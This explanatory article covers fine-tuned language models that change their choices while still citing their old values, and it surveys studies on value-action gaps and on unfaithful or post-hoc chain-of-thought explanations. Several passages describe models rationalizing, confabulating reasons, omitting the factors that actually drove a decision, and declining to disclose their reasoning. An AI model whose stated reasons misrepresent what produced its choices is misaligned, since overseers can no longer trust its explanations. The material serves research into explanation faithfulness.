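# When Fine-Tuned Models Keep Citing Their Old Values While Choosing Differently

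## What it means for a model's reasons to stay the same when its choices change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to make a general text predictor follow instructions, adopt a tone, refuse dangerous requests or prefer one kind of answer to another. After some kinds of fine-tuning, a model makes different choices but still explains them by citing the value it acted on before.

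A hypothetical model gives cautious advice about money. Offered either a certain $50 or a coin flip for $120 or nothing, it takes the $50 and writes that avoiding a loss matters more than a bigger prize. A developer then fine-tunes it to pick gambles, and it picks the coin flip. Caution is its prior value, meaning a value it both stated and acted on before this fine-tuning. If it still writes about avoiding losses, that explanation is a retained reason, because it cites the prior value even though the choice now goes against it.

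Few experiments record both a model's choices and its reasons before and after training, so much of what researchers can say about retained reasons is inferred from studies of related topics.

### Three ways to train the gambler

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects questions with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this per-token update with methods that judge a response as a whole. For the gambler, the data might be a few hundred money questions, each followed by the single letter B. These choice-only data show which option to pick without giving a reason or mentioning caution. What the model says about caution may still change, because the same weights produce both the letter and the explanation.

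A second method trains on preferred and rejected answers. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO). *WildTrace* (2026) describes its data as triplets of a question, a better answer and a worse one. Training widens the gap in probability between the two answers while keeping the model close to a fixed reference copy. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that the model generates no new answers during DPO training. If the rejected answer is only the letter A, training pushes against that choice, but if it is "A, because losses hurt more than gains help", training also pushes against the cautious reason.

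In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from ones the developer supplies. A scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring text more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained to predict human rankings, or a simple rule that gives one point for B and none for A. The update covers everything the model wrote, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. So if the model writes a paragraph in praise of caution and then answers B, the whole text earns the point and becomes more likely, even though the rule checks only the letter. In principle, RL could therefore directly reinforce the model's old reasons while changing its choices.

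RL can fail to change a choice that a model always makes, which matters for very cautious models. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their scores. If the model picks A every time, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Mendi and Bent (2026) met this problem in *Why2Speak* when they trained an assistant to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. On the prompts where the model was confidently wrong, all its sampled decisions agreed, and RL barely improved it.

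Papers do not always use these labels in the same way. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, describe their training as RL, but they used KTO, a preference-training algorithm. In each of ten rounds, they sampled sixteen answers per question and trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. One of their datasets offers a choice between a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky option, much like A and B here. The score depends on which option the model recommends, with a small penalty for bad formatting, and not on the model's reasons. Like Mendi and Bent, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small added matrices that learn the new behaviour while the model's original weights stay frozen.

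### Disclaimers, values, reasons and faithful explanations

Suppose the retrained gambler answers, "I'm an AI and this isn't financial advice. Protecting savings matters more than chasing gains. I'd pick B, because the flip is worth more on average." The first sentence is a disclaimer, and the second is a general statement of values. Only the last sentence gives a reason for picking B, and that reason has nothing to do with caution. A search for cautious words would wrongly count this reply as retaining the old reason.

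Disclaimers are the easiest to set aside. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted a medical disclaimer only where a model stated that it was not a licensed professional and that its answer could not replace professional advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not qualify. The share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such disclaimers can disappear between model versions whether or not the advice changes. They can also accompany the behaviour they warn about, which is why the grading rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count a reply that opens with warnings and then answers a harmful request as compliance.

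General statements of values are harder to classify because they look like reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding scheme for refusals that separates the two. Coders first record what the reply does, regardless of what it announces, since models often announce a refusal and then help, or the reverse. They then record the rationale (inability, policy, ethics or none) and, separately, whether the reply contains a "statement of principle", a broad moral platitude that does not address the case. On 77 refusals, an automatic judge's agreement with human labels, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect, was 0.86 for the rationale and 0.65 for statements of principle. The scheme codes rationales only for refusals, so a study of retained reasons would have to extend it to all kinds of choices.

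Even a reason that clearly concerns the choice may not be what produced it. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Lowering child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government actually acts because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice, whether they are good or bad. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can therefore come with a faithful explanation. A persuasive explanation can also miss the real factors. If the gambler wrote "I pick B because my training rewarded gambles", the explanation would quite possibly be faithful, even though it would be poor financial advice.

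*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that people and at least some language models will give reasons for a choice they didn't make when it is presented as their own. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers, and on some trials the page where they justified their choice secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps and often defended the substitute in detail. Wu then calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When the models had first replied with only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still rejected the false report almost every time.

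Researchers can't measure an explanation's faithfulness directly from a model's reply, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary with the task and the model. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each word of a question influenced the model's answer, did the same for its explanation, and compared the two rankings. They sampled five explanations for each answer. On one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation with the answer was 0.05 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's worst explanations and 0.32 for its best. Since the explanations varied this much while the answer stayed the same, a single sampled explanation per question is weak evidence of the reasons a model gives.

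Retained reasons are a matter of what the model writes, and a researcher can count them without settling whether any of them is faithful.

### Five things the gambler might do

Suppose the training works and the model now picks B. Its replies could take any of these forms:

1. It cites a new reason. "The flip is worth $60 on average, which beats $50."
2. It cites caution and contradicts itself. "Avoiding a loss comes first, so I'd take the flip."
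3. It argues that the gamble is the cautious option. "A sure $50 won't last the week. The careful thing is to give yourself a chance at real savings."
4. It gives no reason. "B."
5. It gambles only in one format. Given lettered options it picks B; asked the same question in an ordinary chat, it recommends the sure $50 and explains why losses matter.

Only the contradiction and the reinterpretation are retained reasons. In a contradiction, the reason plainly favours the option the model turned down, so a reader can catch it by comparing the reason with the choice. A reinterpretation is harder to catch because it connects the old value to the new choice, which makes the reply coherent, and a hurried reader may miss it. Reinterpretation often looks like motivated reasoning, in which a model argues toward a conclusion it is already inclined to reach. Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning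 directly and stress that it may still be faithful, because the text can accurately record a biased process.

The format case differs from the other four because it concerns where the new behaviour appears. This is called compartmentalised behaviour, and the prompt feature that brings out the gambling, here the lettered options, is called a trigger. In ordinary chat, this model's cautious reasons match its cautious choices, so nothing there counts as retained. Within the lettered format, it could still behave in any of the other four ways.

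Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, fine-tuned three models on rules of thumb that break ordinary norms of fairness, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. The models' usual rationale changed from safety to self-interest, which is a new reason. But the retrained models still used some of the language of safety, such as "setting boundaries", to justify hiding information, which comes close to reinterpretation. Because the training texts stated norms as well as actions, these results cannot show what training on choices alone would do.

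Mendi and Bent found a real case of the bare "B". When they trained a model on the decision token alone, its decisions improved, but it largely stopped producing usable reasoning, and prompting did not bring the reasoning back. When they instead left the model's own chain of thought in each training example and still computed the training signal only from the final decision, about 99% of replies kept their reasoning. This does not prove that reasons can outlast a change of choice, because the examples came only from cases the model already got right, so the training put little pressure on it to choose differently.

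### The retained-reason rate

The retained-reason rate is the share of changed choices whose stated reason still cites the prior value:

retained-reason rate = (changed choices whose reason cites the prior value) ÷ (all changed choices)

Suppose the researcher asks the gambler model the same 100 money questions before and after training. On 80 of them, it switches from the safe option to the gamble. In 60 of those 80 replies, it still cites caution as its reason, so the rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

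The calculation excludes the 20 questions on which the model still plays safe. If it cites caution there too, counting all 100 replies would give 80%, but that figure would mix replies that give the old reason for a new choice with replies whose reason and choice still match. The raw counts belong next to the percentage, because a model that changed four choices and kept its old reason for three would also score 75%.

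The 60 then need splitting. Suppose two readers go through them and agree that 36 are contradictions and 24 are reinterpretations:

| What the reply does | Replies | Share of the 80 changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cites caution and contradicts the choice | 36 | 45% |
| Cites caution and reinterprets it | 24 | 30% |
| Cites a new reason | 14 | 17.5% |
| Gives no reason | 6 | 7.5% |

Two models could share the 75% figure and still differ completely in how it divides between contradiction and reinterpretation. A model that mostly contradicts itself has learned a new choice but still gives its old reasons, while one that mostly reinterprets has found a way to make those reasons fit the new choice.

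These figures mean little without a baseline from before training. The baseline first helps establish which choices changed. Models answer with some randomness, so if the original model gives a different answer to 8 of the 100 questions when asked a second time, training may not have caused a few of the 80 changes.

The researcher also needs a baseline for reasons. They can give the original model each question with B filled in as its answer and ask it to explain the choice, a method similar to Wu's false reports. If the original model cites caution 70% of the time, the 75% after training is unsurprising, because this model talks about caution whenever money comes up, whatever the choice. If it cites caution 10% of the time, it would mostly have explained a gamble in some other way, and the training has changed how the model uses the idea of caution.

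A third comparison, with a control model trained for as long on similar questions but without the push toward gambling, would show how many of the missing reasons come from fine-tuning of any kind. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a reasoning model was fine-tuned on medical data with no harmful examples. On 30% of the test questions, at least one of its replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which almost never happened with the unmodified model. In the gambler's case, a reply cut off this way could be miscounted as giving no reason.

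### When citing the old value is no mistake

A model that cites the same value after its choices change isn't always making an error, because one value can favour different acts in different situations. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that lists the values relevant to an act and labels each as supporting it, opposing it or possibly either. In the system's output, "Safety" opposes driving at the road's maximum speed but supports honking ten times at a driver who cuts in.

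The same goes for caution and money. If the person asking will lose her flat unless she has $120 by tonight, a sure $50 still leaves her without a home, so caution arguably favours the flip. Caution is then a fair reason for a model to give for picking B.

A value can also favour one option and be outweighed. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto when it favours an act to some extent but stronger reasons can defeat it. A model that replies "Caution favours the $50, but the flip pays more on average and you can afford to lose" mentions its old value without contradicting itself. Caution doesn't support the choice, though, so the reply counts as giving new reasons.

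To handle this, people could judge which option caution favours on each question without seeing the model's replies. If they find that caution favours the gamble on 10 of the 24 questions where the model reinterpreted it, those 10 replies are no longer suspect, and the count of retained reasons falls from 60 to 50 (from 75% to 62.5%).

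## How well stated reasons match choices in models nobody has retrained

Language models often make choices that don't match their stated values, even before researchers fine-tune them. A fine-tuning experiment therefore has to find a larger mismatch than this to show that the training had an effect. The studies below tested models as their developers released them, so they can show that the mismatch exists without further training, but not which step of the developers' training caused it.

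### Stated values and forced choices

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how far they agreed with each of 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power. They repeated the questions in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic such as work or religion. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one that expressed a given value and one that went against it.

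The main measure is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.564 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.179, although the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs. F1 makes the gap look larger because the models agreed with most values, and F1 as used here measures only how well the two tasks match on the values a model rejects. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values in words and 20 in actions, and 12 of them are the same. It contradicts itself on 16 values, or 16%, but its F1 score is 0.6.

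The lower figure is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model agreed 75% of the time in each task and its two answers were independent, they would match on 62.5% of pairs.

The direction of the mismatch also varies between models. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,421 mismatches, 1,385 were cases where it rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing the value and choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. Claude's pattern is closer to that of a fine-tuned model that still cites its old values while choosing differently, although nobody asked Claude to explain its choices.

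Some of the mismatches may come from the labels. In one example about work in India, a model that had rejected "social power" chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The dataset labels these actions as expressing social power, but they are also ordinary management. Annotators rated 88% of a sample of the actions as correct, so labelling errors could explain a fair part of a 14% to 19% mismatch.

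People show a similar gap between stated values and choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions with four options, each written to express a different value. In one, a separated parent objects that their three-year-old is about to meet the father's new girlfriend at a bouncy-castle party. The options include insisting on being consulted and concentrating on the child's fun. Across ten basic values, questionnaire ratings correlated with actual choices at 0.32 for the ten models and 0.41 for 47 people.

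A low correlation here need not mean that anyone is acting against their values. The models made almost identical choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the average human choices matched them almost as closely. This may be because some options were better advice. Someone who cares about power and someone who cares about kindness might both suggest that the parents sit down and talk.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism and then make 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Overall, the models rated themselves as 77.5% altruistic but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time. Two models went the other way: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were slightly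 more altruistic than its self-rating, and Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% but chose altruistically 62% of the time.

The two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, rescaled to 0–100%. A high self-rating for generosity isn't a prediction that the model will recommend giving away everything in 77.5% of cases. The choices were also deliberately extreme. In a pilot with a balanced middle option, every model chose the middle every time, so Andric removed it. The task also asked for advice to a friend, while the questionnaire asked about the model itself. The 12-point gap is a real difference between two scores, but it doesn't measure how often models break their stated principles.

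Personality questionnaires predict behaviour even less well. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks borrowed from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by asking how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

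This test assumes that a trait should lead to the same behaviour in a model as in a person. If an agreeable model doesn't give in to a user's opinion, it departs from the human pattern, but it never said it would give in. Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids much of this problem. They told models to adopt an agreeable or self-controlled persona, and the models' self-descriptions moved strongly in the intended direction while sycophancy and risk-taking barely changed. So a prompt can change how a model describes itself and leave its choices mostly unchanged. The gambler in the earlier example would do the reverse, choosing differently while still saying the same things.

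Han and colleagues also compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. But only those versions did the behavioural tasks, so the results don't show whether the training changed the models' choices as much as their self-descriptions. The Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a similar benchmark, is more useful on this point because its creators also fine-tuned models.

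### Generic self-descriptions

A model might keep describing itself as careful because assistants in general describe themselves that way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this by using models' self-descriptions to predict their behaviour. A model's answers about itself had a predictive score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for answers about "capable AI agents in general" and 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves. If this holds for reasons too, a model fine-tuned to gamble that still praises caution may be repeating what any assistant would write rather than something specific to its own past.

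Models' descriptions of their own caution may be especially unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) hypothesizes that developers' training treats caution as a virtue, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. In the same study, models' self-descriptions on one trait close to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

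Models also behave differently across kinds of task before any fine-tuning. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares models making decisions in the first person, giving advice and carrying out tasks. The same model's behavioural profiles in these settings correlated at 0.76 on average, with a range of 0.37 to 0.97. The average gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour was 22.7 percentage points. A retrained model that takes risks in its own decisions but advises users to be cautious may therefore have had a similar split before retraining. To tell whether retraining caused the split, researchers need to measure the original model's behaviour in each setting.

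### Changing one fact at a time

A model's general statements about its values don't show how it would explain a particular choice. To test this, researchers can ask the model for a reason, change one fact in the question, and check whether the choice changes and whether the new reason mentions that fact. If changing the fact changes the choice but the new reason leaves the fact out, the explanation isn't fully faithful.

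Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, applied this test to GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage system. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The model decides whether to inspect a safety report first, and must then justify its decision in three to five sentences. Tafveez varied the penalty for inspecting, the likelihood and severity of a problem, and how the prompt presented the evidence.

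The models behaved very differently but explained their choices in nearly the same way. Opus 4.8 inspected the report in 96% of runs and o3 in 48%. An automatic classifier labelled 92% to 100% of the reasons for inspecting and 99% to 100% of the reasons for skipping as weighing expected costs and benefits.

If a developer fine-tuned one of these models to skip every inspection, its retained-reason rate would probably be near 100%, simply because the model already explained everything in cost-benefit terms. This uniformity is partly due to the coding rule, which applied the cost-benefit label to almost any reason for inspecting that contained a comparison, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. A useful count of retained reasons needs a narrower category that clearly favours one option, such as "avoiding a loss matters more than a bigger prize".

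Tafveez then took cases where a model had skipped the inspection and changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Decisions that flipped to inspecting | New reasons that mentioned the changed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A possible named report replaces vague background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
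| The likelihood of a problem rises to 70% (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The models' reasons reflected the influence of cost and severity well, but not that of presentation. Mentioning a report instead of loose records changed about half or more of the decisions, yet many of the reasons the models then gave didn't mention this change. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 almost always mentioned probability, though it changed the model's decision in fewer than a third of cases.

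The probability result is weaker evidence of a bad explanation than it first appears, because inspecting can cost too much to be worthwhile even when a problem is likely. In the full set of scenarios, raising the likelihood of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspections by 13 to 21 percentage points for every model except Opus 4.8, which already inspected nearly every time. Probability therefore had some influence on the choices, but less than the explanations suggest.

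The omissions are harder to dismiss, but this evidence also has limits. Tafveez used 25 cases per model, chosen because presentation had already affected them. Across the whole benchmark, presentation made no difference in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios. The new version also had to reword the sentences about probability and severity, so it changed more than the name of the evidence. A number is also easier to mention than a choice of wording. The experiment shows that a model can leave out a feature that changes its decision, but not how often models do so in ordinary use.

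Tafveez's work also illustrates how easily a coder can mistake a sound argument for an excuse. When models found a problem and launched anyway, the classifier labelled 98% to 99% of their reasons "rationalization". In one case, o3 argued that a documentation error had no functional effect and needed no fix before launch, which was true in that scenario. The label covered any argument that played down a finding, right or wrong. A coder looking for reinterpretations of an old value could make the same mistake with the gambler's reasons when the person asking needs $120 to keep her flat.

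### Asking for the reason first

How researchers ask for the reason also affects the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as fictional Americans with a given political party and housing situation. They asked whether these people would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The models answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a short explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice.

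Each reply was sampled separately, so some answers would differ by chance. The choice-first format gives a rough estimate of how often, because an explanation written after a choice can't have influenced it. For each format, the table shows how often an answer with an explanation differed from the matching answer without one, over 360 comparisons.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice | Difference |
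|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | 17.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | 33.9 points |

Nearly all of the change in Gemma's answers is associated with writing the explanation first, while most of the change in Phi's would have appeared even if it hadn't explained first. The averages show only part of this. Phi's mean barely shifted because its answers moved toward and away from support in almost equal numbers, while Gemma became noticeably less supportive.

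All three models also mentioned distance more often, by 14 to 34 percentage points, when they gave their explanations before choosing. Cai and colleagues counted keywords, so they can't tell whether thinking about distance caused the new choices. The models were also answering on behalf of an invented homeowner, so their answers reveal little about their own values.

The result still affects how to test a retrained model. Suppose a researcher records the gambler's choices as single letters, then asks for its reasoning in a separate run, with the reasoning before the choice. In that second run, the model might write about caution and pick the safe $50. Pairing this explanation with the letter B from the first run would create a contradiction that appears in neither reply. The reason and the choice need to come from the same reply, and the format needs to be the same before and after training.

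### Answers that researchers can read before the reasoning

If a model has effectively settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning may serve to justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They applied it only to the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages to predict answers to new questions.

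The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% correct without it and 89.6% with it. This fits the idea that models work out harder answers as they write.

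Reasoning can change a model's answer even when that answer could be predicted early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models often didn't need the reasoning. But when the researchers supplied reasoning with a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

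A probe may also be detecting features of the question that make one answer likely. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, checked for this while predicting whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer a request or ask for clarification. A probe on the model's own activations was right about 87% of the time, where chance was 50%. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the replies, reached 72%, so much of the signal was available from the prompt alone.

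To test whether the early signal could affect the answer, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of equal size did. One model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw changed its answer and wrote that Messi was a basketball player.

Two of the patterns they found resemble the two forms of retained reason. In confabulation, the model invents a false fact that makes the new answer appear to follow, which is close to a reinterpretation. In non-entailment, the model writes correct premises and then gives an answer they don't support, which is much like a contradiction. Some replies were incoherent, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

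This experiment comes closer than any other on unretrained models to training on choices alone, because the researchers pushed on the answer without supplying a reason for it. But they applied the push at every word, including the answer itself, so they may have changed the final letter directly rather than an earlier commitment. The push also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. Fine-tuning differs, too, because it changes a model's weights, which could alter its explanations along with its choices.

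### Stock refusals and values set aside

Sometimes a model declines to show its reasoning and answers anyway. Jalal-Kamali asked six models questions such as whether to phone an ex three weeks after a break-up, then asked again with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. GPT-5 gave a stock refusal to reveal its private reasoning and then a full answer on 99 of 100 questions. The other five models did this in none of their 500 responses.

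The label for this response applies only if the request for reasoning has "not meaningfully changed" the substance of the answer. But the judges, the other five models, saw only one reply at a time. They could tell that GPT-5 had refused and then given useful advice, but they had to infer that it would have given the same advice without the request. Jalal-Kamali also devised the label after reading GPT-5's replies. The refusals are well established, but the claim that the answers stayed the same is less so.

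Someone counting retained reasons may still find them in the advice that follows the stock refusal to disclose reasoning. GPT-5's answers were labeled as discussing values on 82 of 100 plain questions, but on only one after the request for reasoning. This drop doesn't mean the values disappeared, because each reply could receive only one label. An answer that opened with a refusal and then discussed honesty or harm would usually have been labeled a refusal.

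Jalal-Kamali also tested how often models follow an instruction while distancing themselves from it. One request was to comfort a friend whose father had just died while being "excessively cheerful and playful". On 100 requests of this kind, Llama 3.3 produced the content but disowned it 30 times, for instance by presenting it as satire or as an example of what not to do. GPT-5 did so once. A prompt alone, without retraining, can therefore lead a model to express a value while acting against it.

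In another test, the user told the models to leave ethics out of their answers. DeepSeek-R1, the only model whose reasoning was visible, raised the ethical concern and then dropped it in 83 of 100 cases, and never objected. These aren't retained reasons, because the model mentioned the concern only to exclude it, as instructed.

GPT-5's stock refusals probably come from something in its training, since no other model in the test produced them. But the six models came from six companies and differ in their data, rewards and much else. To trace the refusals to one training step, a researcher would need to put the same questions to copies of GPT-5 from just before and just after that step.

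## Fine-tuning on choices alone

Experiments have had mixed results on whether a model describes itself differently after training on choices alone. In some, models trained to reverse their choices mostly kept their stated opinions. In others, models trained on example choices could then describe their new preferences, in one case as a set of numbers.

### Reversing a model's words or its deeds

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a set of 1,225 paired questions. Each pair has a "word" question, which asks for an opinion, a value or textbook knowledge, and a "deed" question, which puts the same issue into a concrete situation. For example, one word question asks whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. In the matching deed question, the model is a summer camp counsellor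 choosing between a competitive obstacle course and challenges that the children tackle together. GPT-4 wrote the deed questions, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

The options line up, so that picking A in both questions means acting on the stated opinion. The consistency score (CS) is the probability that a model's two answers match on a pair drawn from the test:

CS = P(answer to the word question = answer to the deed question)

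A model that matches on 66 of 100 pairs scores 0.66, and one that answers at random scores about 0.5. Before extra training, scores ranged from 0.49 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo, so these models, like those in the previous section, already had a sizeable gap.

Xu and colleagues trained the models on the 624 pairs about opinions and non-moral values, which have no correct answers. They recorded each model's initial answers, then trained it to give the opposite ones on either the word questions alone or the deed questions alone. They mixed these examples at a ratio of 1:9 with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and ran four rounds of supervised fine-tuning and four of DPO. Training on the deed questions alone resembles the gambler's case, because it pushes against the model's earlier choices without mentioning opinions. The word questions can then be used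 to check whether the model's stated opinions changed too.

Xu and colleagues measured how many answers changed on the trained side and on the untrained side in the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B and ChatGLM3 6B. Answers on the trained side changed much more often. The paper plots these rates as curves without printing the values, so it supports this general ordering better than exact comparisons between models or between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

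Xu and colleagues report that a substantial portion of the untrained answers moved against the trained direction. Suppose a model favours co-operation in words but sets up the competitive obstacle course. If training makes it say that children should compete, its words now match its deed, as long as the deed stays the same. If the deed switches to the team challenge at the same time, the two disagree again.

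The paper presents this as support for its hypothesis that the knowledge behind a model's words and the knowledge behind its deeds are not in "a unified space". If a single belief about competition produced both answers, changing that belief by training on one question should also change the answer to the other.

This is a lot to infer from answers alone. A model can also meet the training target by learning to answer A to the camp question, without changing any belief about children. Another of their tests fits this simpler explanation. When they trained on newly generated situations for each topic, Mistral 7B Instruct's consistency score reached 0.86, compared with 0.71 when they repeated the same question four times. ChatGLM3 6B scored 0.69 and 0.62, and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.63 and 0.53. Varied situations seem to have helped the models generalize, although some of the gain may have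 come from practice on the kind of question in the test.

Some of the initial answers also hardly counted as prior values, even if training later reversed them. The base version of Mistral 7B gave matching answers on only 63% of pairs, yet it assigned very similar probabilities to the options in the two questions. That can happen when a model is nearly undecided and a small difference tips each answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the base models' inconsistency to a lack of strong beliefs. The instruction-trained models had firmer preferences, and their word and deed probabilities were further apart.

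An unchanged opinion also doesn't show that a model still gives the same reasons for its choices. Before any reversal training, Xu and colleagues asked five models to explain the belief guiding a choice and then make it. This changed the consistency score very little, from 0.66 to 0.69 for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 0.54 to 0.48 for ChatGLM3 6B. The models could give reasonable explanations for their choices that didn't agree with their own answers to the word questions. A retrained camp counsellor might therefore still say, when asked for its opinion, that children should co-operate, but explain its choice of the obstacle course by praising competition. The deeds-only experiment would record the unchanged opinion but not the new reason.

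### Newer models and the same question

The models in Xu and colleagues' training experiment were small even when the paper came out. Later work on newer models finds more transfer between what a model says and what it does, though the transfer is still uneven. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing what a model says changes what it does. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values and asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B to rate how much each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to give that value the lowest rating and leave the others unchanged. They also trained a control copy on the same questions with the model's original ratings.

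The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer has only just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives security less weight should judge the refusal more harshly. The score gives full credit for probability that moves to the expected judgement, subtracts probability that moves to the opposite one, and gives half credit for a neutral verdict. Averaged across seven values, the gain was 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. These effects are smaller than they may appear, because moving ten percentage points of probability from one judgement to its opposite would score 20.

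Results differed widely between values, which the averages don't show. Lowering Qwen3's rating for security produced a gain of 60.7, while the same training produced only 12.4 in Llama 3.1. For conformity, the training failed in all three models, with scores between −2.4 and −3.6, even though the survey ratings had shifted. A model can therefore learn to rate a value lower and still judge people much as before. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it depends heavily on the value. Nie and colleagues suggest that wording matters. Statements about taking action carried over better than statements about restraint or deference.

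Xu and colleagues also tried DPO on contrasting statements of each value, and it carried over poorly, with average scores of 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3. This is a reason not to treat all the training in their experiment as equivalent. But the DPO runs used pairs of written statements, while the supervised runs used numerical ratings, so the difference may come from the data as much as from the algorithm.

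A larger experiment found a more regular pattern. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. They then tested kinds of response absent from the training, including how the model copes and how it explains events. Before training, models chose the reply that fitted the belief 17% of the time. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points. For explanations of events alone, the increase was 10 to 24 points. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift.

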